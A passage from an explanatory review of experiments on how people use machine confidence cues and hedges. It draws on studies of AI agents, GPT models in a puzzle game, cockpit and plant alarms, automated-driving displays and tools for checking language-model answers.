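Hathidara then separated two abilities that both raise an agent's AUROC, knowing which tasks are hard for it and knowing which of its attempts at a given task are going badly. The trained agent had learned to rank tasks, and could do so from its first step, before the game had responded. It had not detectably improved at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. The AUROC for that comparison was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after, and no trained version improved significantly on the same tasks. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both failing and successful attempts before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest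 improvement. A second text game, TextWorld, showed a small gain of 0.07 over the first three steps, but it disappeared over the full attempt.

Knowing which tasks are hard helps a user decide what to delegate, but not whether to interrupt an agent that is already running or which of five patches for the same bug to choose. The indicator in the opening example helped the robot's operator with a comparable decision, by dropping when the robot entered a difficult corridor.

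The step number and the length of the output are a much simpler signal of whether an agent will succeed, and are also available while it works. In the part of the study that used recorded games, Hathidara predicted success from these two measures alone, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in three environments, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained confidence. An agent that has been running for a long time is probably struggling, and a user can see how long it has run without asking it. However, running time doesn't help in the first few steps, when stopping would save the most.

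### A weaker signal than the displays supplied

In the display experiments, researchers usually set the cue's accuracy. The students choosing vehicle plans had labels that were right 90% and 60% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. The pilots' icing display had an AUROC of roughly 0.82, excluding its middle level. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, estimates for finished patches had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, or up to 0.64 with a bug hunt.

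The difference matters for the programmer, who can spend 10 minutes testing a patch or risk losing an hour by merging a faulty one. Testing saves time on average only when the chance of a fault is above about 17%. Suppose 80% of an agent's patches are right and it marks the half it is surer of. With an AUROC of 0.55, 83% of the marked patches and 77% of the others are right. The marked patches are then almost exactly at the 17% threshold, so merging them untested saves no time. With the students' AUROC of 0.70, the figures are 93% and 67%. The programmer can then merge the marked patches untested and spend an average of about 7 minutes per patch instead of 10.

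The pilots' results therefore show what people can do with a much better signal than these coding agents gave. An agent with an AUROC near 0.5 is more like the grid-navigation robot with random confidence reports, which participants followed anyway.

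## What harm do miscalibrated and misplaced cues do?

Bad information from a machine can leave people worse off than no information. In a 2001 flight-simulator experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing what an icing aid had detected, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it.

Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the aid was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with the displays did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in kinds of icing the pilots didn't know well. The command display was probably worse because pilots with a status display still have to work out the response themselves, and may notice that something doesn't fit, while pilots given a command can skip that step. The experiment had only nine pilots per group, so it gives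 only a rough estimate of how much worse commands are.

A coding agent's closing note can be a status report, such as "I could not run the tests," or something closer to a command, such as "This is safe to merge." If the pilots' result carries over to these notes, a wrong note does more harm when it is closer to a command.

The pilots' aid gave wrong advice, but a confidence cue can also do harm when the advice is right, because a low figure may lead people to reject correct advice.

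### Confidence that is too high or too low

In two online experiments from 2024, 252 people judged whether each photo they saw showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After answering, they saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their own. People working alone were right on about 65% of the photos, and the AI was right on 70% in every group. The groups differed only in the AI's stated confidence, which averaged 60% for an underconfident AI, 70% for a calibrated one and 80% for an overconfident one, and varied by up to 15 points either way from photo to photo.

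In the first experiment, participants got no feedback on their answers and had trouble noticing that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. People with the overconfident AI switched to more of its wrong answers, and people with the underconfident AI passed up more of its right ones. Both groups gained less accuracy from the AI than the calibrated group did, and the experimenters attributed the whole difference to these changes in what people accepted. The AI's confidence was off by only 10 points on average, whereas coding agents overestimated their finished patches by 34 to 55 points.

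In the second experiment, the researchers told people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. People also practised on 10 photos, with feedback after each one. Most could then recognise the miscalibration, but their accuracy was not significantly higher than in the first experiment.

| Second experiment | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
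| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

(The first row is low presumably because people often had the right answer already and had no need to switch.)

People who were warned about overconfidence switched to fewer of the AI's wrong answers than the matching group in the first experiment. But they also switched to fewer of its right answers (20% instead of 27%), and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

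People lost trust in the overconfident AI's answers, even though these were just as accurate as in the calibrated group. It would have been more sensible to subtract a few points from the AI's stated confidence and otherwise use it as before. The researchers' explanation of overconfidence may have contributed, because it described an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average stated confidence of 80% would get 60%, below their own accuracy of 65%, and would have a reason to prefer their own answers.

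But this can't explain the underconfident group. Their example also had a 20-point gap, so they should have read 60% as 80% and accepted more of the AI's answers than the calibrated group did, but they accepted fewer. People seem to have taken any miscalibration as a sign that the AI was generally poor.

Even the groups shown miscalibrated confidence scored higher than the AI. Adding their gains to the usual 65% gives about 72% and 73%, compared with the AI's 70%. The experiments show that calibrated confidence is better than miscalibrated confidence, but not whether miscalibrated confidence is worse than none, because no group saw the AI's answers without a confidence figure.

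### Confidence that points the wrong way

An average that is 10 points too high is a mild fault. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues) tested a severe one, in which the AI sometimes expressed high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five options each, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The confidence label was high for right advice and low for wrong advice on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and moderate on five.

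Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. Fregosi and colleagues report the underlying errors as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong: final answer still wrong | 35% | 86% |
| Advice wrong, first answer right: final answer wrong | 32% | 12% |

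Labeling right advice as low-confidence did more damage than labeling wrong advice as high-confidence. The first error raised the share of people who failed to correct a mistake by about 50 percentage points, while the second raised the share who abandoned a right answer by about 20. People also had far more mistakes to correct than right answers to abandon, because unaided accuracy on these puzzles was only about 26% in a pilot study. This is probably why the reversed labels removed most of the benefit of the advice but did not push people below their starting accuracy.

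Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they varied something closer to discrimination, since each label either matched or contradicted the correctness of one answer. Eight labels matched and seven were reversed, so over the whole session they were close to worthless, yet people followed them. The researchers kept wrong advice and reversed labels out of the first three puzzles, which may have encouraged this. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the result.

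### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

An agent that hedges only sometimes can misplace its hedges by hedging on a patch that works or by handing over a faulty patch without a hedge. Alarm researchers call the equivalent errors false alarms and misses, and have studied for decades how each affects the people who work with the alarm.

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this literature, is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent, which is narrower than the usual sense of acting on a system's output. Ideally, compliance would depend on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance would depend on how often its silence is right.

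People who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as the "cry wolf" effect. Designers often accept this risk. Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers usually set alarms to go off easily because they assume a missed danger is worse than a needless check. When dangers are rare, that setting makes most alarms false, and in some air traffic control systems well over half may be false.

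The harm from false alarms seems to depend on how many there are. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students watch a hard-to-read gauge over 80 trials and press a key if it left its safe range, as it did in half the trials. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials. One alarm's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all missed failures.

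Students with the false alarms did significantly worse than students with no alarm (d′ of 2.04 versus 3.03). Students whose alarm missed failures had a d′ of 2.61, which was not significantly lower than with no alarm. They caught 95% of the failures their alarm missed. They knew it tended to miss failures, and they could read the gauge themselves.

In contrast, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots detected conflicts between aircraft more accurately with an alarm that gave more false alarms and fewer misses. The two results are less contradictory than they look. The alarm in the gauge experiment sounded in 72 of 80 trials and was right in only 56% of those 72. The simple on-off version of the pilots' alarm was right 72% of the time when it sounded, even with the added false alarms, and its misses had fallen from 10 to 4.

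False alarms can also make people distrust the absence of an alarm. In another experiment, 60 students searched blurred images for a digit using a cue that indicated "target" or "no target". For two groups, "no target" was right 90% of the time, but "target" was right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. Only the group with the more accurate "target" cue measurably relied on "no target". The other group had equally good reason to rely on it, but the false alarms seem to have discouraged them. Changing the accuracy of "no target" had no such effect on how people responded to "target".

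If hedges work the same way, an agent that hedges on too many good patches will lead its users to take its hedges less seriously, and they may also start to doubt the patches that come without one. Dixon and colleagues saw a similar effect. The students' performance on a second task suggested that the students kept watching the gauge even while their alarm was silent, although the alarm never missed a problem.

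The opposite danger is that users treat an answer without a hedge as guaranteed to be correct. An alarm's silence is informative because the alarm is always monitoring for the same danger, but a chatbot's lack of a hedge often means little. Users who rely on it have no separate reliability display to check the answer against.

### Good and bad hedges from the same puzzle partner

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* compares well-placed hedges with hedges a model could produce by itself. The experiment used recordings of a game in which a human Helper sees a target pattern and instructs an AI Worker, GPT-4.1, which must pick the right pieces from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read the recordings from the Helper's side. For each Worker move they had to judge, they chose to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only 36% of the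 moves were right.

Each participant saw one of five versions:

- The Worker's default message, which was often vague or just repeated the instruction.
- The default message plus a precise description of the piece the Worker had picked.
- The description plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The experimenters chose these moves using the true answers.
- The description plus the same hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was above a fixed level.
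- The default message with a view of the Worker's board.

The last column of the table applies the formula for d′ to the average acceptance rates.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Description, hedges from the true answers | 74% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
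| Default message, board visible | 65% | 30% | 0.90 |

With the default message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped considerably without any hedge, because people could compare "blue spiral" with what the Helper had asked for. Well-placed hedges then helped about as much as seeing the board. (The fall from 59% to 34% mentioned at the start covers only the wrong moves that had a hedge.)

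Participants found the model's own hedges about as uncertain as the well-placed ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the Worker's apparent confidence at 57 with the model's hedges, 59 with the well-placed ones and 86 with the description alone. The difference was in which moves were hedged. Of the 42 moves the model marked as uncertain, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedging at random would have done nearly as well.

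Comparing the same moves with and without the model's hedges shows where the harm came from:

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the model's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

A misplaced hedge lowered acceptance of a right move by 38 points, while a well-placed one lowered acceptance of a wrong move by only 16. The effect may have been smaller on wrong moves because people already rejected many of them when the description didn't fit the instruction, which left less acceptance for a hedge to remove.

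The last row is weak evidence that people take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee, because the rise in acceptance of unhedged wrong moves, from 56% to 62%, was not significant. When the experimenters used the true answers to place the hedges, acceptance of these moves fell from 51% to 37%. That suggests that hedges on some moves can make people more careful with the rest, as they may have done in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

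According to the paper, the model's own hedges "can do more harm than good". They were significantly worse than the well-placed hedges at helping people separate right moves from wrong ones. But none of the harm was statistically significant when the comparison was with the same descriptions without hedges. The drop in acceptance of right moves came closest, at 18 points with a p-value of 0.09. With 42 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real, moderate effect, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

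Participants were also judging recordings, so their choices had no effect on the game. They spent about 24 minutes on the task, which is little time to learn how reliable the hedges are, so the results describe first reactions to misplaced hedges. In a longer experiment with feedback, people might learn to ignore hedges. Misplaced hedges would then no longer make them doubt correct moves, but they would also miss any hedges that correctly flagged mistakes.

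Satisfaction was again a poor guide. People rated the interaction smoothest with the default message (4.08 out of 5) and less smooth with the well-placed hedges (3.29).

### Why the model hedged on the wrong moves

To place its hedges, the experimenters asked GPT-4.1 in a separate request to divide 100% of its belief among the 24 pieces. They then measured how widely the belief was spread, using entropy:

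$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to piece $i$. If the model puts everything on one piece, $H$ is 0. If it divides its belief evenly among $k$ pieces, $H$ is $\ln k$. The hedge appeared when $H$ was above 1.34, which is about the spread of a belief divided evenly among four pieces.

Over all 554 moves in the recorded games, 53% of which were right, the probability the model gave to the piece it picked was a reasonable signal, at least on average. The table compares that probability with the token probabilities for the same moves.

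| Signal | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated belief | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The three signals separated right moves from wrong ones about equally well, and the small differences in AUROC were not significant. Rescaling fixed only the overconfidence of the token probabilities.

However, the stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, on the moves that participants judged. These moves came from the first two puzzles of each game, where the Worker made more mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to nearly random hedges, and a model with a better signal could have done less harm. Over all moves, the entropy used to trigger the hedges was also a weaker signal than the stated belief, with an AUROC of 0.55. For the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, it was between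 0.60 and 0.67.

To trace part of the problem, the researchers varied the game's difficulty in two ways. When they made the instructions vaguer, from a full description with the piece's number down to "Place the next piece", errors rose from 0% to 77%. The model's uncertainty reflected this kind of difficulty well, with entropy rising from 1.29 to 2.77, equivalent to going from about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16.

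When they instead added pieces that looked like the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% but entropy barely changed. The model often moved its best guess from the target to a look-alike and was almost as sure of the new guess as of the old one. A hedge based on entropy will therefore catch many errors caused by an unclear instruction but miss many caused by similar options. A coding agent with the same weakness would hedge when a bug report was vague, but edit the wrong one of two similarly named functions without hedging.

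On their own, the models rarely asked for help. With pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were somewhat well placed, as it asked on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had picked the wrong piece and 11% of those where it had picked the right one. With text descriptions instead of pictures, GPT-5 asked more often, but the difference between wrong-piece and right-piece turns was no longer significant.

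### The same hedge on a more accurate model

Even if a model's hedges don't change, they become less informative as the model improves, because there are fewer errors for them to fall on. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, hedges on a share $h$ of its wrong answers and on a share $f$ of its right ones. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedge}) = \frac{(1-a)\,h}{(1-a)\,h + a\,f}$$

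In the puzzle game, hedging whenever entropy was above its median flagged 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones, depending on the model and on whether it saw pictures or text. The table uses 62% and 45%, near the middle of those ranges.

| | Model right 53% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a hedge | 53% | 46% |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 55% | 7% |
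| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 38% | 3.5% |

In 1,000 answers from the better model, 50 are wrong, and 31 of those are hedged. About 428 of the 950 right answers are hedged too, so only 31 of about 459 hedges are on wrong answers.

The weaker model's hedges help someone who would be right half the time alone. They do better by accepting its unhedged answers, which are right 62% of the time, and replacing its hedged ones, which are right 45% of the time. The better model's answers are right 93% of the time with a hedge and 96.5% without one. Few people have an alternative whose accuracy falls between those figures, so the hedge would rarely change whether they should accept an answer.

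In the puzzle game, a smaller share of the marked moves were wrong when the model made fewer errors overall. GPT-4.1 with pictures was wrong on 47% of its moves, and 53% of the moves the rule marked were wrong. GPT-5 with text had the better signal, but it was wrong on only 28% of its moves, and only 38% of the marked moves were wrong.

People who ignored the better model's hedges would mostly be acting sensibly. If each person checked 20 hedged answers, they could expect to find one or two errors, and about a quarter of the people would find none. But the model might use the same words for a serious doubt as for a trivial one, and people would have learned to ignore both.

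People who took the hedges seriously could make more mistakes. If a correct response means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one, participants in the puzzle experiment responded correctly to about 56% of moves with the description alone and 54% with the model's own hedges. With the same acceptance rates and a model that was right 95% of the time, the figures would be 77% and 60%. People would probably accept more moves from such a model, so the real difference might be smaller, but unnecessary doubt does more harm when the model is more often right.

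A hedge that is usually wrong can still be worth heeding if a missed error would do much more harm than an unnecessary check. Alarms are made sensitive for the same reason. Suppose the programmer with the 10-minute test uses an agent that is right 95% of the time and hedges as in the table. If a faulty patch wastes an hour, the chance of a fault is well below the 17% threshold for both hedged and unhedged patches, so the programmer should merge everything without testing. If a faulty patch wastes four hours, the threshold drops to about 4%. Hedged patches are now above it and unhedged patches below it, so the programmer should test only the hedged ones. This saves only about a minute per patch, taking an average of about 9 minutes compared with 10 for testing everything and 12 for testing nothing.

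If a model hedged less often using the same signal, it would miss most of its errors, and most of its hedges would still be on right answers. The estimates here assume that the model is right 95% of the time and that its uncertainty scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If it hedged on only 3% of its right answers, it would catch about 7% of its wrong ones, and 89% of its hedges would be on right answers. To catch 62% of its errors with half of its hedges correct, it would need a signal with an AUROC of about 0.94. The entropy signals in the puzzle game had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.67.

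## Are uncertainty cues ignored when people are busy?

The people who judged hedged moves in the puzzle game had no other work to do, but a programmer may be reading one agent's note while two other agents are still running. In most of the experiments on alarms and vehicles, people with a second task still responded to a confidence cue. How much the cue helped seems to have depended on how informative it was and how much work it took to follow.

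Being busy can change how a person uses a cue. They may not notice it, or may notice it but decide as if it weren't there. They may act on it without checking anything else, which is efficient if the cue is good but dangerous otherwise. They may also use it well but spend effort they needed for something else. We can't distinguish these cases by a low response rate to a warning, because ignoring a warning that is usually wrong can be a sensible way to use it.

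### Likelihood alarms during a second task

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a likelihood alarm, an early example of a machine that signalled its uncertainty. People kept a moving cursor on target while the alarm warned them of problems by colour or in synthetic speech. The researchers concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

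Wickens and Colcombe describe the result more narrowly, saying that the likelihood alarm helped people handle alarms better when the tracking was difficult but didn't improve the tracking. The experiment had only four participants, so it shows that a spoken likelihood alarm can work but not how reliably.

Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, varied the workload in a larger experiment at Old Dominion University. Thirty students had to do tracking, resource management and system monitoring at the same time. They responded to more true alarms with a likelihood alarm than with an on-off alarm, whatever their workload, and were better at telling true alarms from false ones. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, a conference paper that appears to cover the same experiment,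 report that the results were most noticeable under high workload. The advantage should have shrunk under high workload if busy people ignored such cues.

In a 2014 experiment, 60 people played control-room operators at a chemical plant. They used subtraction to work out chemical orders. Every eight seconds, an automatic system also tested a container and showed either a green light or an alert, and the participants decided whether to repair the container. A correct order earned 1.5 points and a wrong decision about a container lost 2, so neglecting either task lowered their score.

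Half of the participants could not check alerts. The table shows how they responded to an on-off alarm and to the two levels of a likelihood alarm.

| | Alerts per 100 containers | Alerts that were right | Alerts people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off alarm: "too high" | 68 | 43% | 67% |
| Likelihood alarm: "too high" | 16 | 88% | 99% |
| Likelihood alarm: "possibly too high" | 52 | 29% | 31% |

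Overall, people acted on 47% of the alerts from the likelihood alarm, compared with 67% from the on-off alarm. With the likelihood alarm, they ignored more false alerts but about the same number of true ones. Participants couldn't tell a true alert from a false one at the same level, so the rates in the table imply that both groups repaired about 19 of the 29 faulty containers that triggered an alert. The group with the on-off alarm also made about 26 unnecessary repairs, compared with about 13 in the group with the likelihood alarm.

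People with the likelihood alarm also completed more orders, probably because they spent less time on needless repairs.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk ran a similar experiment with 44 students and added an alarm with a third alert level. People again made fewer wrong decisions with the likelihood alarms, and again this was because they made fewer unnecessary repairs, not because they caught more faults. But this time they completed no more orders than people with the on-off alarm, so the evidence for better decisions is stronger than the evidence for better performance on the other task.

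The students with three levels of alert acted on all 16 of the strongest alerts (which were right 88% of the time), 12 of the 18 in the middle (50%) and 1 of the 34 weakest (18%). Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may have been treating the weakest alert like a green light, which would reduce the scale to "act" and "don't act". If so, an on-off alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Busy people may have little use for extra levels of alert when they can only act or not act.

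Participants in both experiments had practised with the alarm and heard a sound after every wrong decision. Wiczorek and colleagues also told their participants how often each kind of alert was right. The participants were busy, but unlike many chatbot users, they already knew what the cue meant.

### A middle level that helped nobody

The main evidence on the other side comes from two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds. The on-off alert was a red border or a voice repeating "conflict". The likelihood alert added a middle level, an amber border or a voice repeating "traffic".

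The middle level brought no general benefit in either experiment, and it made some aspects of performance worse. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with the likelihood alert. Pilots responded to conflicts faster with this alert when the tracking was easy, but more slowly when the tracking was hard. In the second experiment, they distinguished conflicts from safe passes less accurately with the likelihood alert when the tracking was hard.

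These results may not show that busy people can't use a graded cue, because the pilots' cue was much less informative than the one in the chemical plant. In the second experiment, the on-off alert was right 72% of the time. The top level of the likelihood alert was right 71% of the time (30 of 42), and the middle level was right 50% of the time (10 of 20). Pilots had an extra category to interpret, but the strongest warning was no more reliable than the on-off alert. In the chemical plant, the extra level split an alert that was right 43% of the time into one that was right 88% of the time and another that was right 29% of the time.

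The middle level also covered the aircraft that pilots themselves found hardest to judge, those that would pass at three miles (a conflict) or four (not a conflict). An amber border therefore led busy pilots to check the aircraft for which checking helped least.

The second tasks also differed. Tracking needs the eyes and a hand continuously, while a person can pause between subtractions. No experiment has varied the cue's quality and the type of second task together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

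The likelihood alert also failed to offset the effects of frequent false alarms, although two sources differ on what those effects were. Wickens and Colcombe found that tracking error was about 11% lower in the experiment with more false alarms and fewer misses, perhaps because pilots felt less need to keep watching the traffic display. Colcombe's 2006 dissertation on four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, reports that more false alarms worsened performance on both tracking and a memory task. Both sources found that a middle level of alert didn't help.

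### Relying on a cue because there is no time to check

Busy people might depend more on uncertainty cues, because they have less time to verify anything. The icing experiment offers some support for this, since pilots without a confidence display were especially likely to follow wrong advice when they were busy.

The other half of the participants in the chemical-plant experiment could click on a container to see 15 or 16 green marks, which settled whether it was faulty. People with the on-off alarm checked 92% of the alerts and acted on 1% without checking. People with the likelihood alarm also checked 92% of the weaker alerts, but they checked only 37% of the stronger ones and acted on the rest without checking.

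The group with the likelihood alarm made about 54 checks for every 68 alerts, compared with 63 in the on-off group. The two groups made about the same number of wrong decisions, and the likelihood-alarm group completed more orders. Its members relied on the cue instead of checking mainly where the cue was right 88% of the time. Each person left about 10 alerts unchecked for this reason, and only about one of those would have been false.

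In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking harder and found that the likelihood alarm no longer had any benefit over the on-off one. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the proposal that people lean on cues when checking is difficult, because a more informative cue should then matter more as checking gets harder. It also contrasts with the earlier experiment, in which the likelihood alarm helped people who couldn't check at all.

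Workload may also change how risk affects trust. In another experiment, people with a heavy workload reported no more trust in automation than people with a light one. But when the workload was heavy, higher risk increased their trust, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This suggests why overreliance could be most likely when mistakes are most serious, though it doesn't show that people checked the automation less.

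### A display that drivers had to keep watching

Drivers in an automated car may be reading or working when the car needs them to take over. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, put 34 people in a driving simulator for 20 minutes while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. During the drive, they searched for a target among other shapes on a tablet.

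Some of the drivers had a display behind the steering wheel that showed an animated heartbeat and a heart rate. The rate was 50 beats per minute in clear weather and rose to 140 in thick fog, which can interfere with a car's sensors. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. Near the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car approached a stationary vehicle and signaled the driver to take over with seven seconds left.

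Drivers with the display took over more safely. Their shortest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They weren't significantly faster to touch the controls, but they probably already knew what was around them. When the experimenters froze the simulation earlier in the drive and asked about the traffic, drivers with the display answered more questions correctly.

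Eye tracking shows how this happened. When the fog came down in the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, drivers with the display cut the share of time they spent looking at the search task by 22 percentage points. Drivers without it didn't significantly change where they looked. Drivers could have seen the fog by looking up, so the display may have helped mainly by signalling to busy people when it was worth doing so.

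Using the display took effort. Drivers who had it completed fewer searches than those who didn't, even in clear weather when the heartbeat was at its slowest. Before the takeover request, they spent 12% of their looking time on the display alone. They rated the work as more effortful, as operators with the robot's confidence indicator had. The drivers particularly disliked having to keep watching for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep this up for longer, especially if the car were driving safely. They cite earlier research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes. Busy people who use a cue well at first could therefore stop noticing it over time.

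Uncertainty displays don't always have this drawback. In a study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), drivers who saw the car's uncertainty as a row of seven bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without the bars, yet took over control of the car faster. A cue can let a busy person attend to something else, provided they trust it to change when the situation does.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, Kunze (2019) developed a peripheral display, which drivers can take in without looking straight at it. In a further simulator study, this display took less effort to monitor than the heartbeat display, and the benefits for driving and trust remained. This suggests that much of the extra work came from looking at the heartbeat rather than from thinking about uncertainty.

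Every driver in the heartbeat experiment experienced one failure, which came when the display was at its maximum. The experiment therefore tested how busy drivers respond to a correct warning. It didn't test what happens if the car fails while the heartbeat is slow. In that case, a driver who had learned to use the display to decide when to look up might be in more danger than one who had never had it.

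### A diagram in place of a web search

People usually check a language model's answer by leaving it to follow a link or search the web. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether the level of detail in an uncertainty cue affects how often people do this. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could click links in the answer or use a search panel beside it.

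A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty cue. The others each saw one of these:

- A bar with one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, which the model had stated.
- A diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure.
- Red shading on individual words, based on their token probabilities.

The table gives the results, with d′ calculated from the first two rows. Clicks and searches are per 100 answers.

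| | No cue | Whole answer | Arguments | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82% | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 47% | 56% | 51% | 58% |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Link clicks, right answers | 39 | 48 | 20 | 38 |
| Link clicks, wrong answers | 85 | 67 | 37 | 61 |
| Searches, right answers | 27 | 22 | 15 | 35 |
| Searches, wrong answers | 33 | 33 | 32 | 37 |

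None of the cues significantly changed how many questions people got right. People who saw shaded words accepted significantly more answers, both right and wrong, but their ability to tell the two apart did not change. They may have accepted more because a model usually assigns a high probability to its next word, which leaves most of the text unshaded and makes the answer look safe to accept.

The diagram was the only format that significantly reduced checking. People clicked a link on 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without a cue, and ran a search on 25%, compared with 34%. People who saw the diagram also reported relying on the AI's answer more often. But complacency alone doesn't explain this, because they accepted no more answers than people without a cue and were less confident in their own final answers.

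The drop in searches was almost entirely on right answers, where people had less need to search, much as the plant operators skipped checks on their most reliable alerts. Link clicks fell on both right and wrong answers, and fell more on wrong ones. The experiment detected no net effect on accuracy, but with 48 people in each group, it could have missed a modest harm or benefit.

It is also unclear whether the uncertainty figures caused the change. Unlike the other formats, the diagram laid out arguments for and against the answer, and one participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. People may have relied on the arguments instead of searching, and paid little attention to the numbers beside them. If so, they used a weaker check than it appears, because the arguments came from the same model as the answer.

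People with the diagram didn't finish significantly faster, so reading it may have used up the time they saved on searches. Villavicencio and colleagues don't mention a time limit or a second task, and someone in a hurry might skip the diagram, the search or both.

### Five checks for a long answer

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a busy reader's situation by limiting how much people could check. They asked 18 regular users of language models to prepare a long answer, such as a biography, for a teammate. Participants could check only five statements, for instance by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model, and then wrote a note about what they had found and what was still uncertain.

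Each person did this once with a simple cue and once with U-Lens, a tool the researchers had built. The simple cue labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens listed particular details or relationships in the text, starting with the most doubtful, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it. The sentence labels were based on scores from the same statistical model that U-Lens used to rank details.

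| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Correct judgments of checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

All of these differences were significant except the last. With the labels, about three of the five checks went to real errors, and with U-Lens nearly all of them did. Several participants said the labels marked too many sentences, so they still had to decide where to start. When people can make only a limited number of checks, a cue that flags half the text still leaves them to do most of the choosing.

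Participants said the work was easier mainly because of the ranking, but the ranking can't account for all of the time saved. Once a person had chosen how to do a check, doing it took about 50 seconds less with U-Lens, which adds up to more than four of the six and a half minutes saved. For example, people who knew that a location might be wrong knew what to look for on the Wikipedia page. They followed the tool's main suggestion for how to check in only 43 of 90 cases, so the description of the problem may have been more useful than the recommended action.

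The drawback was that people stopped reading the unmarked text, and six of the 18 raised concerns of this kind. One said of a mistake in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence." Another said the tool could add work when there was no hurry, because they felt they had to look for problems it had missed. The table's results mostly cover statements that people chose to check, so they don't show how many errors remained in the text people skipped.

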